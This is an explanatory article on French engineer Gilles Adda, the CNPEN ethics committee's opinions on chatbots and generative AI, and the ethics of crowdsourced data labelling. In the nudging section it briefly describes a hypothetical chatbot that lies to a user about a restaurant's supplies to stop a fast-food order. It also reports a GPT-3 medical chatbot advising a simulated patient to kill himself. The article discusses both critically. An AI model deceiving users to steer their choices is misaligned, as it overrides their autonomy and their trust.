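# Gilles Adda and the French digital ethics committee's opinions on chatbots and generative AI

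## Adda's career and his place on the committee

Gilles Adda, born in Paris in 1959, is a French research engineer who works on speech recognition and the collections of recordings and text it requires. He joined the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 1992. From 2019 he sat on the CNPEN (Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique), a pilot committee that advised the French government on the ethics of digital technology. The committee adopted an opinion (*avis*) on conversational agents, or chatbots, in 2021 and another on generative AI in 2023. Adda contributed to both opinions, which had no legal force. He had previously co-written a critique of underpaid online labour in language research and helped draft a French charter on language data.

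Adda's interest in ethics developed alongside his engineering work. In a February 2020 CV, he listed "ethics of corpus development" under the same heading as building corpora, the collections of speech or text used to make language software. People have to record, transcribe and label this material, and Adda had been doing or organising that work since the 1980s.

### From stenotype to speech recognition

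As a young man Adda wanted to be a cabinetmaker, according to a portrait that the CNRS (2010) published when it gave him its Cristal medal. Instead he studied mechanics at the École centrale de Lyon, then computer science at Orsay, south of Paris. While writing his thesis he worked for the company Systex, where he designed software that turned stenotype notes, a phonetic shorthand, into letters and then words so that broadcasters could subtitle programmes for people with hearing loss. He finished the thesis, on the automatic recognition of large vocabularies, in 1987. The Ministry of Culture then employed him as an engineer at LIMSI, a computing laboratory in Orsay, to build corpora when few existed.

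Adda had to choose between working as a researcher or an engineer at LIMSI, and he chose engineer. He told the CNRS that he liked teamwork and didn't much want to write reports. He stayed at the laboratory, which later became part of a larger one called LISN, and by 2020 he headed its department of language science and technology. He also ran IMMI, a laboratory for multilingual and multimedia information, in 2014 and 2015, and helped found the speech-technology company Vocapia, where he was scientific adviser.

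Much of his research deals with natural speech. Matsoukas, Gauvain, Adda and colleagues (2006) described a system that LIMSI and the American company BBN built together to transcribe broadcast news and telephone conversations. Adda also helped create a corpus on which laboratories could compare their systems for French. Gravier, Adda, Paulsson and colleagues (2012) presented this corpus, ETAPE, which contains 30 hours of television and radio. They chose recordings with plenty of spontaneous talk and with several people speaking at once, which is hard for a recogniser to handle.

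He also worked on languages with few or no written resources. Luxembourgish speakers often switch to German or French, sometimes within a sentence, so a program that gathers Luxembourgish text from the web must first identify the language of each passage. Lavergne, Adda, Adda-Decker and Lamel (2014) built such a filter and used the collected text in a speech recogniser that reached a word error rate of 25%. That rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a human transcript. A rate of 25% is poor for dictation but can be good enough for searching an archive.

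In the BULB project on unwritten languages, Adda and his colleagues collected recordings of Basaa and Mboshi, two Bantu languages of central Africa. They wanted to give linguists software that could propose where words begin and end in a language without a dictionary. *Adaptor Grammars for the Linguist* (Godard, Besacier, Yvon and colleagues, 2018), which Adda co-authored, tested 162 grammar settings on each of two Bantu languages. Adding facts about the particular language to a generic grammar raised the score for finding words by about 30% over a strong baseline. This result fits Adda's remark to the CNRS eight years earlier that, after automatic processing, "il faut rajouter de la connaissance" (you have to add knowledge).

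### Why language technology needs people's data

The speech recognisers on which Adda made his career combine two statistical models. Given audio A, the program looks for the word sequence W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability of hearing those sounds if someone spoke those words, which engineers estimate from transcribed recordings. The second is the probability of the word sequence itself, which comes from a language model. The simplest language model estimates the probability of a word after two given words by counting how often all three occur together in a corpus and dividing by how often the first two do. The language model helps with words that sound alike, such as the French *verre* (glass), *vert* (green) and *vers* (towards). A recogniser cannot tell these apart from the sound alone, but after *boire un* (drink a), *verre* is the most probable. A sequence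 that never occurs in the corpus has a count of zero, so engineers apply statistical smoothing, which shifts a little probability from sequences in the corpus to those missing from it. Testing also needs human labour, because error rates are measured against a reliable transcript.

Annotation, the human work of labelling, transcribing or judging language data, is slow, and Adda took part in efforts to get more labelled data from the same amount of work. In a trial of the CAMOMILE annotation platform, Poignant, Budnik, Bredin and colleagues (2016) had people label 716 speech segments by hand, then used software to extend those labels to 3,504 stretches of video.

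Modern language models still assign probabilities to text, though they no longer use a table of counts. The CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) explains that an algorithm first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of tokens that occur in similar contexts closer together. A calculation called attention then adjusts the weight of each token according to the others. The American company OpenAI trains its GPT models to predict the next token. When a model writes, a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects its choice of token. A low value favours the most likely token, while a high one gives more varied text. The committee wrongly wrote that token order does not influence the regularities picked up by a transformer, the usual design of such models.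 Attention on its own does ignore order, so designers add information about position, without which a model could hardly distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

This first stage of training needs no annotation, because the next token in the text serves as the answer, but it needs an enormous quantity of writing that people produced for other purposes. Annotators are needed afterwards, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compare or rate a model's answers under the developer's instructions, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In 2023, the committee judged that this process was neither transparent nor verified. The question of who does the labelling, and on what terms, therefore applies to these models as well as to the recognisers for which Adda first needed labels.

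### How the CNPEN came about

French researchers had wanted an ethics body for computing for some time. The computer scientist Max Dauchet recounts this history in *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), a collective book by members of the committee and others, edited by Germain, Kirchner and Tessier. In 2010 the CNRS and Inria, the national institute for computer science, each began studying the question, and both studies recommended following the example of bioethics. In 2012 the two organisations pooled their efforts in a commission called CERNA, which Dauchet chaired for six years. CERNA was part of the research community and dealt with research ethics.

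Jean-François Delfraissy became president of the state's bioethics committee, the CCNE (Comité consultatif national d'éthique pour les sciences de la vie et de la santé), in January 2017. He recalls in the foreword to the book that he then made sure people with digital expertise joined. The *Arrêté du 26 décembre 2017 portant nomination au comité consultatif national d'éthique* of the Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé (2017) appointed Adda, whom the CNRS had proposed, and Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist from Inria who had coordinated its 2010 study. In July 2019 Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Delfraissy to set up a pilot committee for digital ethics. Kirchner became its director, and Adda became a member.

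The committee first met on 4 December 2019. According to the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2022), it had 27 members, followed the model of the CCNE and began with three referrals (*saisines*), which are government requests to examine a question: chatbots, self-driving vehicles, and medical diagnosis with AI. The CNPEN's published biographies include a member of parliament, a retired judge of the Conseil d'État, a co-founder of Mozilla Europe, a historian of religions, and many computer scientists. Some members had ties to the industries under discussion, so they knew the products well but may also have had an interest in them. Jérôme Perrin was scientific director of the Renault group while the committee studied self-driving cars, and Adda advised a speech-technology company while it studied chatbots.

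### From referral to vote

The committee took up questions referred from outside or chose its own, according to a short note on its procedure (CNPEN, 2022). A working group, which could include outsiders, then drafted an opinion, and the full committee met monthly to debate the drafts in progress. The committee could also hold public consultations. Working groups at its parent body, the CCNE, included both experts and non-experts on the subject and relied on documents and hearings (CCNE, 2021). Camille Darche, secretary of the chatbot group, observed several CNPEN working groups and wrote in a chapter of the 2022 book that they kept returning to the question of whether an issue belonged to ethics at all.

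The group started work on the CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) in January 2020, a few weeks before the pandemic ended in-person meetings. It held three interviews, with a professor working on sleep and addiction, a sociologist, and staff of a company that analyses job interviews automatically. Between June and October 2020 it ran a public call for contributions. The questionnaire covered twenty topics, from lies told by chatbots to when a chatbot should admit it has no answer, and around 100 people and institutions replied. The group spent three working sessions on the replies and chose not to tally the answers. That was defensible, because people who volunteer for such a questionnaire are not a representative sample of the population, but it also means that nobody can tell how many respondents held the views that the committee described as split and strongly polarised.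 The members present at the plenary assembly adopted the text unanimously on 15 September 2021.

The committee completed the second opinion much faster. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, sent his referral on 20 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT, and the plenary adopted the opinion on 30 June. The annexes record no public call. The group heard seven people: three who worked for the state, two Google employees, one person from the national supercomputing agency and one from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. None of them was a teacher or labelled data for a living.

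### Adda's part in the two opinions

Adda had a larger role in the first opinion than in the second. In 2021 he belonged to the working group, whose co-rapporteurs, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum, led the drafting. Devillers, a professor who studies emotion in spoken interaction with machines, also worked at LISN. Grinbaum was a physicist and philosopher at the French atomic energy commission. The other four members were the roboticist Raja Chatila, the judge Caroline Martin, the computer scientist Serena Villata and the law professor Célia Zolynski.

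In 2023 the co-rapporteurs were Chatila, Devillers and Grinbaum, and the other four members of the working group were Kirchner, Martin, Perrin and Catherine Tessier, a specialist in the ethics of autonomous robots. Adda was not in the group. He is listed separately as one of seven people who "also contributed", including Zolynski and the committee's drafting assistant, Anaëlle Martin. The annex does not specify their contributions, which could range from written passages to comments on a draft.

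The committee issued both texts in its own name, so their recommendations are evidence of what the assembly was willing to adopt, but very weak evidence of what Adda thinks. The 2021 vote was unanimous only among the members present, and the statement of the vote on the title page does not name them.

### What Adda has said about AI himself

Few sources record Adda speaking about AI in his own name. The French trade site ActuIA lists only two articles on its *Gilles Adda* page, one of which concerns a committee bulletin on telemedicine. The other, *The LIAvignon chair organizes a conference debate on artificial intelligence*, announced a round table on very large self-supervised models at Avignon University on 15 November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adda was on the panel with researchers from Google and Hugging Face. The topics were whether these models were an evolution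 or a revolution, and whether universities and European companies could still take part in making them. ActuIA published the programme, but no public account of what Adda argued there is known.

In the 2022 book, Adda and the bioinformatician Christine Froidevaux wrote a chapter on how digital ethics differs from bioethics, given that the two seem to proceed in a similar way. The subject was a natural one for him, since he sat on both committees. *Language Report French* (2022), written with Vasilescu and Yvon, is a four-page chapter in a European survey of language technology. His published work closest to the subject of the 2023 opinion is technical. *Projet Gender Equality Monitor (GEM)* (Adda, Buet, Ghannay and colleagues, 2023) reports on a project about the place of women in French broadcasting, part of which measured social biases in language models across several languages and cultures.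 The papers on paid online labour and on documenting data are by far the fullest record of his own ethical positions, and they predate ChatGPT by years.

### The permanent committee

The CNPEN was a trial committee, and its members used the 2022 book to publish a manifesto for a permanent and independent successor. The government created one, the CCNEN (Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique), by decree on 23 May 2024. It has twenty members besides its president, with three-year terms that can be renewed once. The President of the Republic, ministers, universities and certain foundations may refer questions to the committee, and it may also choose its own. Its predecessor issued nine opinions, some jointly with the CCNE, according to the CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024).

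Kirchner was appointed president of the CCNEN in February 2025 (CCNEN, 2025). That spring, the heads of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, each named a member. The other eighteen were not named until September, more than fifteen months after the founding decree. The *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2025) lists six former CNPEN members, including Chatila and Grinbaum, who were co-rapporteurs of the 2023 opinion, but not Adda. The CNRS, which had put him forward for the CCNE in 2017, this time proposed Annabelle Collin. Adda had meanwhile taken up other ethics work. The Health Data Hub (2024), which runs France's national platform for health data, listed him as a member of CESREES, the committee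 that examines research projects seeking to use such data.

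## Crowdsourced labour and the ethics charter for language data

In May 2010 Adda and his LIMSI colleague Joseph Mariani presented a workshop paper in Malta on the legal and ethical problems of Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where requesters pay workers small sums for short tasks, such as five US cents for translating a sentence. Language researchers liked MTurk because it gave them annotated data for a tenth of the usual cost or less. *Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold Mine or Coal Mine?* (2011), an opinion column in *Computational Linguistics*, is the best-known version of the critique. In it, Fort, Adda and Cohen described MTurk as "an unregulated labor marketplace".

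They first showed how common the practice had become. On 5 November 2010 they searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, for the phrase "Mechanical Turk" and got 124 hits. They checked these by hand and found that 86 of the papers had used MTurk in the research. The results included 35 papers from a single workshop on MTurk, so the count somewhat overstates everyday use, but the search also missed at least one paper whose authors had mentioned MTurk only in their talk.

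### How many people did the work

More than 500,000 people had registered as MTurk workers, and many researchers imagined the tasks filling the idle minutes of an enormous crowd. Fort and colleagues tried to work out how many people were really doing them. A public tracker counted about 700,000 tasks a week. It missed tasks that workers finished within an hour of posting, and it counted a task once even if several people did it. Panos Ipeirotis, who had built the tracker, suggested multiplying by 1.7 to restore the fast tasks and by 5 to allow for the repeats:

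700,000 × 1.7 × 5 = 5,950,000 tasks a week

Ipeirotis had also surveyed 1,000 workers, who each gave a range for the number of tasks they did in a week. Together they reported between 138,654 and 395,106 tasks, or roughly 139 to 395 each. Dividing 5.95 million by these averages gives 15,059 to 42,912 workers. Other data suggested that the most active fifth did 80% of the tasks, which would be 3,011 to 8,582 people.

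The multiplier of 5 was a guess, and a multiplier of 3 would cut all these figures by 40%. A bigger problem is the assumption that the people who answered the survey were typical. The Pew Research Center notes that nobody outside Amazon can draw a random sample of workers, because their contact details are confidential. Researchers have to post a survey as a paid task, and someone who spends all week on the site is more likely to take it than someone who logs in twice a year.

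Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated how many people work on the platform. From March 2015 to July 2017 they posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes. Each worker could answer it once in 30 days, and 39,461 people answered at least once. To estimate the total, including those who did not answer, they used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If n₁ workers answer in one month, n₂ in another and m in both, the population is about n₁ × n₂ / m. For April and June 2015 that is 2,812 × 2,828 / 593, or 13,410 workers.

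This formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer. If workers differ in their propensity to answer, *a*, the regulars appear in both months and make the overlap too large by a factor of 1 + Var(*a*)/E(*a*)², where E is the average and Var the variance. The population estimate is then too small by the same factor. Difallah and colleagues used the number of times each person came back to estimate how propensity varied, and concluded that about 78% of workers had never answered. This gives a population of 39,461 / (1 − 0.7793), or about 178,800. A more cautious method gave a lower bound of 97,579.

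The 2011 estimate has the same weakness. If people answered Ipeirotis's survey in proportion to how active they were, the average respondent did more tasks than the average worker, again by a factor of 1 + Var/E², and the true number of workers was higher than 15,059 to 42,912. But the gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because the 178,800 figure covers everyone available over 28 months, in a population where half the workers left within about 400 days, while the 2011 figure describes a typical week in 2010.

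Difallah and colleagues' estimate that about 2,450 workers were available at any given time also deserves little weight. They multiplied the population by the average propensity, which gives the number of people expected under their model to answer the survey in a month. At one survey every 15 minutes, at most about 2,900 people could have answered in a month, however many were working.

The later study does support the claim most important to the ethical argument, that activity on MTurk is very uneven. If a small group of regulars does most of the labelling, a researcher who posts a task is mostly hiring those regulars.

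### Pay, motives and the market for lemons

In 2011 the average MTurk worker earned less than $2 an hour, and one study that Fort and colleagues cited put the figure at $1.25. In surveys, 20% of workers said MTurk was their main source of income and another 50% said it was a secondary one. Among workers in India, 30% said they used it to make basic ends meet. The surveys also partly support a common defence of the platform, that workers were students or parents at home who enjoyed the tasks and were glad of some pocket money, since 60% called MTurk a fruitful way to spend free time and get some cash.

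These surveys probably over-represented heavy users, so the true share of workers who lived mainly off MTurk may have been below 20%. But that group did more than a third of all the tasks, and the share of tasks is more relevant to a requester.

The workers also had very few rights. They could not bargain collectively, had no practical way to complain about a requester, and had no guarantee of being paid for work they had done properly. Ross and colleagues had suggested in *Who Are the Crowdworkers?* (2010) that anonymity makes this worse, because requesters who know nothing about a worker may find it easier to offer an unfair price or refuse to pay. At least one American university would not let its researchers spend grant money on MTurk, for fear that long-serving workers would claim the status and benefits of employees.

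Fort and colleagues explained the low pay using the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, the "market for lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will only offer a low price, so owners of good cars keep them off the market and the average quality falls. On MTurk, requesters cannot easily tell careful workers from spammers, who answer at random or use robots, and believe that higher pay would only attract more spammers. So the pay stays low and careful workers leave. Newcomers who don't yet know how little they will earn replace them, which keeps the number of workers stable. Fort and colleagues rejected the explanation that there were too many workers, since requesters struggled to fill large jobs and to find speakers of particular languages.

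This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Urdu speakers can be scarce while people who can label English text are plentiful. Requesters can also give the same task to several workers and compare the answers, or filter out bad work in other ways, which reduces the uncertainty that Akerlof's argument depends on. Difallah and colleagues found high turnover and a stable population, as the argument predicts, but they did not test whether the workers who left were better than those who stayed.

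Fort and colleagues also warned that if researchers kept boasting that they could produce any resource for almost nothing, funders would come to prefer projects that promised 10 or 100 times more data for the same money. MTurk prices would become the standard, and laboratories would no longer be able to get grants to employ trained annotators. The column gave no example of a funder that had already behaved this way.

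The column recommended ways to change how data was produced without asking researchers to give up cheap data altogether. These included software that does part of the annotation, better tools, and games such as Phrase Detectives, in which volunteers label text for fun. It also suggested that the professional associations look into building their own platform with high employment standards, and that researchers press funders to require ethical review and fair labour practices in crowdsourced projects. It pointed to companies that guaranteed a minimum payment, such as Samasource.

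### The case for MTurk

The low price was a real benefit, particularly for languages and tasks that no funder would otherwise have paid for. The quality was often good enough too. Fort and colleagues accepted that MTurk transcriptions and translations could be used to train and test statistical systems, but argued that this held mainly for simple tasks. One team had found that untrained workers did well at choosing the right sense of a word from about three options. When Vikas Bhardwaj and colleagues tested words with about nine and a half senses, a few trained annotators did better than a larger number of MTurk workers. In another study, a standard classification program did better than the workers at sorting businesses into categories, so there was little reason to pay people for that task, however low the price.

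The argument that workers choose the tasks freely is harder to answer. Someone who accepts $1.25 an hour presumably prefers it to the alternatives, and a boycott would take that option away. The column's survey figures show that many workers needed the money, which is a reason both to pay them more and to keep the work available. Its proposals for better platforms and funding rules avoid this problem if the better-paid work goes to the same people, but games played by volunteers would not replace the income of workers who relied on MTurk.

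Pay seems to have risen somewhat since. CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit MTurk workers, reported that the average payment per task on its own service rose from $1.05 in 2016 to $1.44 in 2020. This is weak evidence about wages because it doesn't account for how long the tasks took. The survey by Difallah and colleagues paid five cents for about 30 seconds, or $6 an hour. But no worker could fill an hour with that survey, and time spent looking for the next task is unpaid.

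Complaints about unreliable payment have continued after the debate over MTurk. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* reports that the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 current and former freelancers for Scale AI, a data company whose clients have included OpenAI and Meta. The newspaper found that payments were routinely late or cancelled.

### Samasource and the Kenyan labellers

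Samasource, which the 2011 column praised for offering "at least a fair wage", later shortened its name to Sama. Its business model was impact sourcing, which *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) defines as employing disadvantaged people at outsourcing centres to reduce poverty and create secure jobs.

In January 2023, TIME published *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation of Sama's work for OpenAI (Perrigo, 2023). Perrigo reports that OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text in November 2021, many of them describing violence or sexual abuse. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector of toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT.

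OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama told TIME that workers could earn from $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered its buildings, benefits and supervisors. For comparison, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Three employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

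A dollar buys more in Nairobi than in the United States, so these wages are not directly comparable with those on MTurk. But the episode shows a weakness in the 2011 advice. A client who paid $12.50 an hour to a company with a good reputation could easily believe that the labellers were well paid, because their wages cannot be worked out from the contract price.

Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI had asked for images in categories that included illegal material. As a result, most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs. One labeller told TIME that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

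More recent evidence comes from Fairwork, a research project that scores employers out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African offices in 2023. Fairwork first gave Sama no points, but raised the score to 5 after Sama supplied more evidence and promised 24 changes. In the follow-up, Fairwork (2025) gave Sama 3. The score fell partly because Fairwork had given credit for promises in 2023 but required proof in 2025 that Sama had carried them out. Fairwork found too little evidence that Sama had made seven of the 24 changes.

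Sama paid above the legal minimum and on time. In August 2025 it raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, nearly 50% more than the basic salary of the labellers in the TIME story, before adjusting for inflation. That was still below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants. No worker had a permanent contract, even after several years. Fairwork awarded Sama no point for representation. Adda and his co-authors had criticised the same lack of collective bargaining on MTurk. Fairwork based its assessment on interviews with 32 workers, who are not a representative sample. It found them through unions, other contacts and social media because Sama refused access to its sites.

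### What the Ethics and Big Data Charter asks

Long before the TIME story, Adda and several colleagues had turned from the wages on one website to the wider question of how researchers can find out where data come from. In *Where the data are coming from?* (2014), Adda, Besacier and colleagues called paid crowdsourcing only one symptom of how their field was building its corpora. Their remedy was the Ethics and Big Data Charter, a questionnaire that accompanies a data set.

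According to Fort and Couillault (2013) in *La Charte Éthique et Big Data*, four French organisations started the project, namely ATALA, AFCP, Aproged and Cap Digital. ATALA and AFCP are learned societies for language processing and speech research, Aproged is an association concerned with digital content, and Cap Digital screens projects that seek funding. Alain Couillault led the task force. Adda was one of seven writers and represented both AFCP and his laboratory. The credits list the writers alphabetically, so his name comes first.

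The provider of a data set fills in the form and signs it. In the English version, Adda, Ayache and colleagues, in *Ethics & Big Data Charter*, ask about three main subjects:

- **Traceability:** where the data came from, who created or altered them, what skills those people had, what contract they worked under and how they were paid. If the provider used crowdsourcing, it must name the platform and state the amount paid. It must also explain how it obtained consent for personal data and how it checked quality.
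- **Intellectual property:** the licence for the data set, any restrictions on material from third parties, and any rights that contributors acquired through their work.
- **Specific laws:** rules that apply to health, financial or personal data, and whether the provider complies with them.

The Charter sets no minimum wage and forbids nothing. A provider who paid one cent a task could answer every question truthfully and sign. De Mazancourt, Couillault and colleagues, including Adda, explain in *Faire du TAL sur des données personnelles* (2015) that the form gives users enough information to judge for themselves whether data is ethical, but doesn't make it so. That can only work if users or their funders are prepared to reject data produced under bad conditions.

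### Checking existing corpora

In *Evaluating Corpora Documentation with regards to the Ethics and Big Data Charter* (2014), Couillault, Fort, Adda and a colleague tested how much of this information was already public. They took the language resources cited most often in recent conference papers, read each one's website and one or two main articles about it, and marked whether these answered the Charter's questions.

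| Information | Share of relevant resources that gave it |
|---|---|
| A person to contact | 100% |
| How the provider transformed the data | 81% |
| Licence | 50% |
| Whether anyone checked quality | 38% |
| Skills of the people who did the work | 39% |
| Their type of contract | 0% |
| Their type of pay | 0% |
| Amount paid, if crowdsourced | 33% |

The questions about skills, contracts and pay concern the 71% of resources that involved human work. Only 11% had used crowdsourcing, and the article doesn't give the number, so the 33% of these that reported pay may be a single corpus out of three. Even so, the result doesn't fit the view of MTurk as the secretive option, because at least one crowdsourced corpus reported what its workers had earned, whereas none of the resources in the study indicated whether their annotators were salaried or subcontracted.

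Missing information also carries over from one resource to the next, because 75% of the resources were built from other resources. A researcher who uses a new corpus may depend on labels that unknown people made for an earlier one, under unrecorded conditions.

Two surveys in 2015 suggest that researchers often knew how the people who produced their data had been paid, but didn't publish it. Fort and Couillault (2016), in *Yes, We Care!*, received complete answers from 102 people in the French-speaking research community and 200 internationally. About 57% of the French-speaking group and 67.5% of the international group said they had this information. Fort and Couillault suspect that researchers considered it irrelevant to a scientific article. If so, a journal could fix the problem by asking for it. The percentages may be too high for the whole field, since people who care about ethics are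 more likely to complete a survey about it, and Fort and Couillault admitted that their questions leaned towards ethical concerns.

### Uptake and limits

Cap Digital adopted the Charter and put a version of the form online for companies preparing project proposals. The drafters also proposed it to the ANR, France's main research funding agency, and to the DGLFLF, the Ministry of Culture's department for the French language. By 2015, according to de Mazancourt and colleagues, many bids for public money mentioned the Charter in their technical description. But a year later Fort and Couillault acknowledged that people had seldom used it to document language resources. They thought it had done more good by getting researchers to talk about ethics. Known completed charters include one for a corpus of spoken French and one for recordings of patients after thyroid surgery.

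A second version was meant to be an electronic form linked directly to the data, with fuller treatment of personal information. De Mazancourt and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with ODISAE, a project to analyse emails between companies and their customers. Each company replaced names and identifiers with similar invented ones before any text left its premises, and the project's partners signed a confidentiality agreement. These measures let the partners do the work, but outside researchers could not check the conclusions because they could not see the emails.

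Replacing names doesn't make people anonymous. In interviews recorded in Orléans in 1968, one speaker mentioned that their father had founded the largest ophthalmology practice in the city, which would let a local person identify the family. Fully anonymising the emails would have meant rewriting them by hand, which ODISAE's budget did not cover. Users can learn from a completed charter which of these steps a provider took, but the charter cannot remove the conflict between privacy and open science.

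The EU AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for this summary, in which companies list their main sources of data, such as public data sets, licensed collections and scraped websites. Unlike the French Charter, the requirement has legal force, but the template does not cover who labelled the data or what they earned.

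## The 2021 opinion on chatbots

The opinion on chatbots answered one of the Prime Minister's three referrals of July 2019. The CNPEN adopted it on 15 September 2021 and published it that November. It contains 13 recommendations on the use of chatbots, 10 design principles and 11 questions for researchers.

The committee's public call drew 96 replies, by the more exact of the CNPEN's two counts. Contributors disagreed most about how human a chatbot should seem. Some thought that a conversation only works if the user treats the chatbot a little like a person, while others wanted to stop chatbots from using the word "I". Some saw no more harm in insulting a chatbot than in insulting a fridge, but others thought it degraded the person doing it. Nearly everyone agreed that chatbots should be transparent and respect their users' autonomy. They also agreed that what is acceptable depends on a chatbot's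 purpose and who is using it, a view that shaped the whole opinion.

Only four of the opinion's 13 recommendations name a public authority or the legislator, although the CNPEN's press release for the opinion, *Agents conversationnels* (2021), says that the recommendations are for public authorities and the design principles are for industry. Most of the others are about what manufacturers should do, and manufacturers are free to ignore them because the opinion has no legal force.

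### Why users treat a chatbot as a person

The committee started from the claim that people spontaneously attribute thought, will, feelings and even a gender to anything that talks to them, whether an oracle, a god or a machine. It called this the projection of human traits. Even a simple program can prompt it. ELIZA, written at MIT in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own phrases into questions. Some of the students who helped its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, tended to think that it really understood them, according to *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024), an opinion by COMETS, the CNRS's ethics committee.

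The illusion usually passes quickly, though a name or a tone of voice can strengthen it. The CNPEN worried most that users might go on to treat the chatbot as responsible for what it says. A chatbot that introduces itself with "I am your doctor" takes on the authority of a profession whose members can lose their licence for bad advice. The program cannot be penalised in this way, and if users blame it anyway, they overlook the people who built and sold it.

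The committee accepted some projection, because a "virtual nurse" may depend on it to keep patients following their treatment. But it held that users should never see a chatbot as "a responsible person, even by projection". In Recommendation 1, the committee therefore asked manufacturers to limit how far they personify chatbots and to warn users about the resulting biases, but it did not say how much personification is too much. Under Recommendation 2, anyone talking to a chatbot must be told clearly that it is a machine, in a form and at a time suited to the case.

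California already had a disclosure law, in force since July 2019, but it only covered chatbots used to sell something or to influence voters. France had no equivalent. The EU AI Act makes disclosure a general duty from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies do not have to tell users they are dealing with a chatbot if that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The law firm CMS notes that companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

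That exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception. The committee, however, thought that knowing a chatbot is a machine does not protect people enough, since some become emotionally involved with it anyway. COMETS made the same claim three years later, citing several research articles.

### Who is responsible

Since the machine cannot be responsible, the CNPEN divided responsibility among four parties:

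- **The user**, who may be at fault for malicious or inappropriate use.
- **The developer**, who designs and programs the chatbot.
- **The trainer**, who selects and sorts the data and optimises the learning algorithms.
- **The manufacturer**, who puts the chatbot on the market.

Developers and manufacturers always bear some responsibility, and each one's share depends on the circumstances. In the case of lies, the committee focused on what the manufacturer did beforehand to limit the possibility of manipulation, because a chatbot that produces a false statement has no intention to deceive.

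This usefully counters the excuse that "the algorithm did it", but the committee gave no method for working out the shares. It also did not say whether "trainer" includes people who only label data, like the workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI and had little control over what the labels were for. Users will naturally complain first to the company that built the chatbot, but if the chatbot runs on another company's language model, its builder may be unable to inspect the training data.

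### Nudging and manipulation

A nudge subtly steers someone towards a choice while leaving the other options open. The economist Richard Thaler popularised the idea, and the CNPEN gave the example of a chatbot that encourages someone to exercise by mentioning their athletic friends. A harder case is a chatbot that won't order a fast-food meal for a user who has done too little exercise. It could lie that the restaurant had run out of supplies, which might work, or explain the medical reasons at length.

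The committee asked whether a nudge serves the interests of the developer, the user or the community. It was troubled even by useful nudges if users did not know about them. Under Recommendation 5, a manufacturer that designs a chatbot to influence behaviour must tell users so and get their consent, which they can withdraw at any time. Under Recommendation 6, manufacturers should try to rule out malicious manipulation and threats, and let users report unwanted messages so that the developer can change the system.

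Consent is a weak safeguard here. The committee observed in an annex on data protection that people in a hurry care little about what happens to their data as long as they can solve their problem. There is no reason to expect them to read a notice about nudging more carefully. The committee also called for strict limits on manipulation regardless of its usefulness or context, but none of the 13 recommendations sets such a limit. Under the recommendations, a manufacturer may influence users as much as it likes once they have agreed, unless the manipulation is malicious.

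The draft EU AI Act that the committee discussed in 2021 would have banned subliminal techniques that distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm, as well as systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups. The final Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the harm must be significant. The committee's consent rule would also cover milder cases, such as the chatbot with the athletic friends.

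### Children, patients and body data

Children already talk to toys, and a toy that answers can influence them through what it says and the emotions it seems to have. In Recommendation 7, the committee asks public authorities to study these effects and regulate chatbots in toys according to their impact on children's language, emotions and cultural development. This is one of the few recommendations that a manufacturer could not meet just by giving more information.

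The CNPEN reported that some people confide in a chatbot more easily than in a psychiatrist because they expect no moral judgement from it, and that what they reveal may later help a human doctor. A chatbot is also available at night. But patients who trust a chatbot enough to confide in it may also follow its bad advice. In Recommendation 8, the committee asks manufacturers to respect the dignity and autonomy of vulnerable people, to design medical chatbots so that patients don't trust them too much, and to remove any confusion between these chatbots and qualified doctors.

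The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin illustrated the risk with a medical chatbot that the start-up Nabla had built on GPT-3 in 2020, against OpenAI's advice. In tests, the chatbot told one simulated patient to kill himself and advised another, who described the signs of a pulmonary embolism, to watch a video about stretching. Alexei Grinbaum, one of the co-rapporteurs, told the newspaper that health chatbots in actual use still followed decision trees, which allow only the paths their designers have set. People who ask a chatbot built on a language model a medical question don't have that protection.

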